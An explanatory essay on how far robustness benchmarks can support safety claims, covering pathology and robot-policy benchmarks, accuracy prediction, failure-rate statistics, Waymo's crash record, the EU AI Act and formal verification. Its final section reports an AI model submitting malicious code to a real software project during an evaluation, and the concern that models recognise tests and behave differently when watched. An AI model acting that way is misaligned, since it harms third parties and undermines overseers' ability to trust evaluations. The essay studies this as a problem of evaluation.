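Tests that played no part in that decision are better evidence. The researchers had kept two scanners and three stains out of training. On combinations that included at least one of them, the models' success rate at finding the matching tile among 256 rose from 75–98% to over 99% across scanners, and from 56–83% to 88–93% across stains. Average AUC on 38 slide-level classification tasks also improved for every model. But the models' probabilities became less reliable in several cases, and accuracy on PathoROB's own images changed by at most half a point despite large gains in the index.

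*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026) reports a similar result for ten models, whose average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87 with no loss of performance elsewhere. As of September, the paper didn't describe its training method, so other groups couldn't repeat the work. SPECTRA's code is public. Its results suggest that broad data and purpose-built training are partly complementary here, since the method improved features learned in broad pre-training.

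### Robots whose surroundings change mid-task

Robot manipulation experiments can test more directly how policies handle changes that happen during use. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and many recent control policies score nearly perfectly on it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (October 2026) adds 22 shifts that are in place before the robot starts and 20 that occur while it is working, such as the target object moving, an obstacle appearing or the camera failing briefly. The researchers ran 17 published policies on eight tasks. The table shows success rates for five of the policies.

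| Policy | Normal conditions | Shift before the run | Shift during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |

Across the 17 policies, those that did better in normal conditions mostly still did better after a shift, as with accuracy on the line and the tabular models that Loza and colleagues tested. The published scores give a rank correlation of 0.93 between success in normal conditions and success when conditions change during the run, and 0.77 when the shift is in place beforehand. LingBot-VA performed best both in normal conditions and under changes during the run. However, FastWAM beats π0.5 by 4.5 points in normal conditions and loses to it by 3.7 when conditions change during the run. The researchers conclude that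 a high normal score doesn't imply robustness. That is right about the size of the drop, which averaged 26.5 points for changes during the run, but it is less convincing as a claim about rankings.

The score in normal conditions is a poor guide for choosing between policies near the top, which is where buyers would most want to use it. LingBot-VA and OpenVLA-OFT are 1.4 points apart in normal conditions but 17.2 points apart when conditions change during the run.

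Testing a robot with a change in place from the start doesn't show much about how it handles the same kind of change during a run. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target location for an object was changed before the run, but only 29.2% when the location changed during the run. The order was reversed for camera changes, with 6.3% success when the camera was changed before the run and 60.8% when it was changed during the run, perhaps because the robot had already done part of the task by then.

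The researchers also saw policies reach for an object that was no longer there, and make nearly the same movements when given a meaningless instruction. These policies may be repeating memorised movements, though the researchers note that these examples alone don't prove it. All these tests took place in simulation, so they can only suggest how a real robot would behave.

### Predicting accuracy before deployment

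If benchmark scores don't carry over reliably, a developer might estimate accuracy at the new site directly, using unlabelled images from that site. These are often easy to get, while labelling them requires an expert. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts with labelled reference images. If the model gets 90% of them right, the developer finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If 72% of the images from the new site exceed that level, the predicted accuracy there is 72%. Another method, Agreement, estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer.

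*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets, including six from WILDS. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the models, where 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation and −1 means an exactly reversed order. It called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
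|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial damage) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| WILDS satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| WILDS camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| WILDS tumour patches | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods work well on artificially damaged data, where earlier papers had mainly tested them, but almost all fail on the three worst-group tests, where spurious correlations are strong. Yu, Li and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently label a blond man as not blond, so its confidence doesn't reveal the error. They also split another dataset into groups that had no strong spurious correlation. The methods they tried there still worked,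 so splitting the data into groups does not by itself cause the failure.

A negative correlation is worse than none, because a developer who trusts the method will tend to choose the worse models. On the tumour patches, two other methods reached correlations of 0.75 and 0.80, but one scored −0.85 on online comments and the other −0.96 on Waterbirds. Without labels, the developer can't tell whether the correlation is positive or negative. Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the best model is good enough.

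Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tried to do without data from the new site, using only statistics of a model's weight matrices. Their October paper covers 116 models of text, images, proteins and other data. Several of the statistics measure how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over different directions. One is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values (which measure how much the matrix stretches each direction) divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 12/9, or 1.33, while four equal values give 4. In their theory, a shift can do damage in more ways when features spread over many weak directions.

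Across all 116 models, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the loss of accuracy under shift. When Bae and colleagues sorted the models into 15 groups by architecture and type of pre-training, and chose a statistic for each group, the average strength of the correlation rose to 0.824. However, the direction of the correlation varied between groups. A higher value of the chosen statistic went with a larger drop in accuracy in vision transformers but a smaller drop in convolutional networks. For average stable rank, the correlation was 0.81 in text models and −0.89 in protein models with the same general architecture and training objective.

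Choosing the statistic after seeing the results makes high correlations easy to find, because each group contains only 5 to 16 models. With five models, an unrelated statistic has a 13% chance of showing a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative. Someone who tries five unrelated statistics has about a 51% chance of finding at least one such correlation. Bae and colleagues did record their predictions before testing new families of brain-signal, genomic and protein models, and the direction was right in all three fields. That is a proper test, but guessing would get all three directions right one time in eight. The number of parameters, which needs no theory, had an average correlation of 0.686 and did as well or better in six of the 15 groups.

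A more basic limit is that a statistic based on a model's weights alone has the same value whether a hospital changes its dye or buys a blurry scanner, because the weights are the same in both cases. For now, labelling a small random sample from the new site is a safer check. With 200 labelled images and a true accuracy of 80%, the estimate will usually be within about 5.5 percentage points of the true value. The check will need repeating as conditions change.

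### Where gains did carry over

Some gains have carried over to new conditions. Koh and colleagues cite work in which training on artificially blurred images improved accuracy on naturally blurry photographs. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours, with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several pathology models still performed well, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This fits the result from WILDS, where one slide from the new hospital closed about half the gap.

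In these cases, the researchers knew which change to expect, and the training data contained examples of it. SPECTRA had the same advantage, and its gains extended to scanners and stains it hadn't trained on.

A benchmark is also more informative when it resembles the intended use. For five of their six practical tasks, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt could predict a network's accuracy better by using both its ImageNet score and its average on the other practical tasks than by using the ImageNet score alone. But visual resemblance is an unreliable guide. Better ImageNet networks helped most on microscope images of proteins, which look nothing like ImageNet, and hardly helped on photographs of cassava leaves, which look fairly similar to it. The researchers suggest that large networks help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement.

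The expected change may need to match the real one closely. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one fine-tuned on the original LIBERO tasks and the other also on data from LIBERO-Plus, an earlier benchmark of robustness on the same tasks. The extra training made no useful difference on the new shifts. With it, the model succeeded 59.2% of the time when the shift was in place before the run and 63.8% when it came during the run, compared with 59.3% and 64.3% without it.

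## How much can a safety claim rest on a robustness benchmark?

Suppose a company says its tumour detector is safe because it did well on a robustness benchmark. The company could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a benchmark can add |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy: the detector is more accurate than older ones at new hospitals | Labelled slides from several new hospitals | Most of the evidence, if its hospitals resemble the buyers' |
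| Failure rate: the detector misses an obvious tumour in fewer than one slide in a million, at hospitals of a stated kind | A huge random sample from such hospitals, or a smaller one combined with other arguments | Early warning of weak spots |
| Worst case: nobody can make the detector miss a tumour by altering a slide within stated limits | A mathematical proof, or repeated failure of attacks adapted to the detector | A disproof, if an attack succeeds |

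Benchmarks such as WILDS are built to measure average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about rare failures. A tumour detector that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy has halved its errors but still gets one slide in 20 wrong, and the average counts a missed obvious tumour the same as a mistake on a borderline case.

A low failure rate doesn't imply safety under attack. If one slide in a billion fools the detector, a hospital will probably never encounter one, but an attacker can search for one, and random sampling can't rule out that such slides exist.

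### What zero failures can prove

If a system fails in a share p of trials, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. The requirement rises to about 4.7 million trials if one fails and 6.3 million if two fail. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so even a perfect score would show only that the error rate on similar images is below about 3 in 10,000.

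The trials also have to come from the deployment distribution. Suppose a self-driving car completes three million test trips without a serious failure, but only 1% of those trips are at night, compared with 10% in use. Failures might happen only at night, which would make them ten times as common in use as in testing, so the bound weakens from one in a million to one in 100,000. In general, if no kind of situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, the bound becomes 3w/n.

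Now suppose that 2% of trips in use involve snow and the tests included none. The car might fail on every snowy trip, so the bound on its overall failure rate is just over 2%, about 20,000 times weaker than before. Another three million dry trips would hardly change that, because snow is an out-of-support shift and the trials provide no bound on the failure rate in snow. More night driving would be an in-support shift, which weakens the bound by a known factor if the developer knows how common night trips are.

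We can't convert a failure rate on a benchmark's hard cases into a failure rate in use unless we know how often each case occurs in use.

### Test miles and fleet miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how many miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive to support three kinds of statement with 95% confidence.

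| Statement | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one (no failures allowed) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the last row leaves a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't use test driving alone to show, before release, that their cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2016) added that such comparisons hold only if the cars are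 tested "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human driving.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has driven almost as far as the smallest mileage given for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about three crashes where 58 were expected. Although three is a small count, its 95% interval reaches only 8.8, so the reduction is at least about 85% if the human figure is right.

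TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an analysis linked to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, also found fewer crashes for Waymo than for human drivers, at 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

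This is good evidence for a failure-rate claim about injuries in a stated setting, which is more than any robustness benchmark has provided. It doesn't extend to deaths. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would have to be free of fatal crashes, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low to judge them. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, an exact version of their last calculation would require about 580 million miles. The fleet could reach that in under two years at its early 2026 pace.

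The comparison also leaves out freeways, and the five areas it covers get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Even under these conditions, the reduction in injury crashes varies by crash type. It is 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear crashes. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception, although Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there. Results could therefore differ in a new city with a different mix of roads.

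Waymo also combines miles from many software versions, but the 3/n bound assumes that the system stays the same. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so much of the total comes from recent versions, but a new version could still behave differently. Outsiders can't calculate the bound at all for many other companies, because studies of this kind require operators to publish their mileage, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out.

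### What justifies a release

Waymo collected these miles after removing the drivers, so the miles can't have justified that decision. A developer needs some other reason to be confident before release.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineering mailing list by someone who co-wrote a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's work, argues that test driving should be treated as adding to earlier confidence, since nobody develops a car without taking precautions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose engineers believe that a car has one fatal failure per billion miles, but that an overlooked flaw might raise this to one per 50 million. The car then drives 100 million miles without a fatal failure. The chance of this is 90% without the flaw and 14% with it. Engineers who were 90% sure that there was no flaw should now be 98% sure, while those who were only 50% sure should now be 87%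 sure. The conclusion they can draw from the same miles therefore depends heavily on the quality of the earlier evidence.

Part of that evidence comes from limiting the conditions in which the system may operate. An operating domain is a written description of those conditions, such as types of road, speeds and weather for a car, or scanners, stains and tissue types for a tumour detector. Testers can then sample from a defined set of conditions. In the earlier example, the one-in-a-million bound holds again if the car never drives in snow.

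But snow can start during a trip, so the car also has to detect unfamiliar conditions and have a fallback, such as pulling over. A tumour detector's fallback might be to pass the slide to a pathologist. Both the check for unfamiliar inputs and the fallback can fail. A check that relies on the model's confidence can miss inputs on which the model is confidently wrong, and a car that stops in a traffic lane creates a new hazard. A check set to catch nearly all unfamiliar inputs raises many false alarms, which makes the system less useful.

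Monitoring after release can reveal conditions that nobody anticipated. It is also needed to check that repairs work. Hawkins (2026) reports in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that some problems with Waymo's cars persisted after a software fix.

A safety case joins these parts into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In an invented example, conditions leave the operating domain on one trip in 10,000, the detector misses one such change in 20, and one missed change in five leads to a serious failure. Multiplying these rates gives one serious failure in a million trips from this cause. Testers can use a few hundred trials to check that the detector misses no more than one change in 20, which is far easier than running three million trips to check the overall failure rate directly.

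The figures can be multiplied only if each one holds when the events covered by the earlier figures have occurred. Fog that blinds the cameras may also blind a detector that uses the same cameras, so the detector's miss rate could be close to 100% just when the car needs it. The few hundred trials also have to include the kinds of change that will occur, which brings back the problem of sampling. A safety case lets reviewers see and challenge these assumptions, but it doesn't guarantee that they hold.

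Waymo says it uses a safety framework and a safety case to judge each new software version, and crash statistics to check that process later. Its pre-deployment evidence includes simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such tests focus on dangerous situations that would take many millions of miles of driving to encounter by chance, but the results depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces those situations.

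### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess creditworthiness, to be robust. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires them to resist attacks, including inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no numerical threshold and names no benchmark, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

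Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match paragraph 4 of Article 15 to robustness under natural shifts and noise, and paragraph 5 to robustness under attack. They criticise the Act for leaving "robustness", "lifecycle" and "consistent" performance undefined. They also point out that Article 15 applies to whole systems, while machine-learning research mostly tests models. The broader scope makes sense for safety, because a good fallback makes a system safer without changing its model's benchmark score.

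Article 15 doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, a July 2026 amendment set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Cars fall under a separate part of Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that products in that part are mostly not directly subject to the Act, but the laws for each sector will eventually include corresponding requirements.

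Late technical standards were one reason for the amendment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed a European standard on quality management as published, and those on risk management, cybersecurity and conformity assessment as still in draft.

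The plans for robustness have apparently changed. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* describes a draft on accuracy and robustness that was open for comment until January 2026. In Portail Qualité's later list, a draft on transparency has the same number, and none of the major European drafts listed has robustness in its title.

Two industry documents are more specific about the process. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, was first published in 2020, and its third edition came out in 2023. It calls for an independently assessed safety case that covers the operating domain, foreseeable hazards, and the machine learning and monitoring in use. It doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark for driving performance.

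ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO must later renew, replace with a full standard or withdraw. It asks developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the training and test data, look for weaknesses in the component's outputs, and support an assurance argument with evidence that they keep collecting once the component is in use. Robustness is one of the properties it addresses, but the developer has to justify how much is enough. Under either document, a benchmark score can be only one piece of evidence in the safety argument.

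### What a formal guarantee covers

Some researchers want proof to do what sampling can't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that high-stakes AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, because testing can't cover every situation. Their framework has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
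- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

A proof can cover more cases than any set of tests. Suppose a classifier reads the brightness of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, computes the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1, and reports a tumour if the score is positive. With brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.3, the score is 0.8. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the lowest possible score is 3(0.7) − 2(0.4) − 1 = 0.3, which is still positive, so none of the infinitely many permitted changes can alter the answer. With changes of up to 0.2, the lowest score is −0.2 and the guarantee no longer holds.

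Some verifiers for neural networks work in a similar way, carrying a range of possible values through each layer in turn. The ranges tend to be wider than necessary, so the verifier may fail to prove something true. The proof in this example supports a worst-case claim, which a benchmark can't do. But it shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right, and it assumes that every change stays within the limit.

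Proofs about real networks depend on similar assumptions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks receive five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and the proofs assume that these numbers are correct. A similar proof for a camera-based system would need a mathematical definition of every image that contains a pedestrian, which nobody has. Some verifiers have also ignored the way computers round numbers, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that attackers could use this to fool networks with supposedly proven robustness.

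In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) makes the broader objection that proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects those symbols to the world. For the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that helps to create a dangerous virus, he thinks the biology is too complex to model and the starting conditions are too hard to measure.

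Dalrymple and colleagues allow for imperfect world models. They describe a scale that runs from having no explicit model to having one derived from the laws of physics, and a cautious model can cover a range of outcomes instead of predicting one. AI systems have also become much better at writing proofs since 2024, so proving things is less of an obstacle. But better proofs don't make the world model more accurate, and Dickson's objection still seems strong for open-ended systems.

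A guarantee can be very useful for narrower components. A car at 50 kilometres an hour that brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 16 metres, so a developer could prove that a controller which always keeps a longer gap, plus an allowance for reaction time, will never hit a stationary obstacle. On ice, the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared, and the car would need 48 metres to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its assumption about braking would be false. The developer has reduced a vague worry about unfamiliar roads to one quantity the car can monitor, the available braking, but still needs evidence from real roads to know how reliably the car can monitor it.

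### Models that may recognise a test

Test results for frontier models, the most capable general AI systems, can also mislead because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were in a test. The lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both, and even thousands of trials without an attack wouldn't resolve this if a model can tell trials from real use. In October, the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed with Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.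 METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, even if their test results stay the same.
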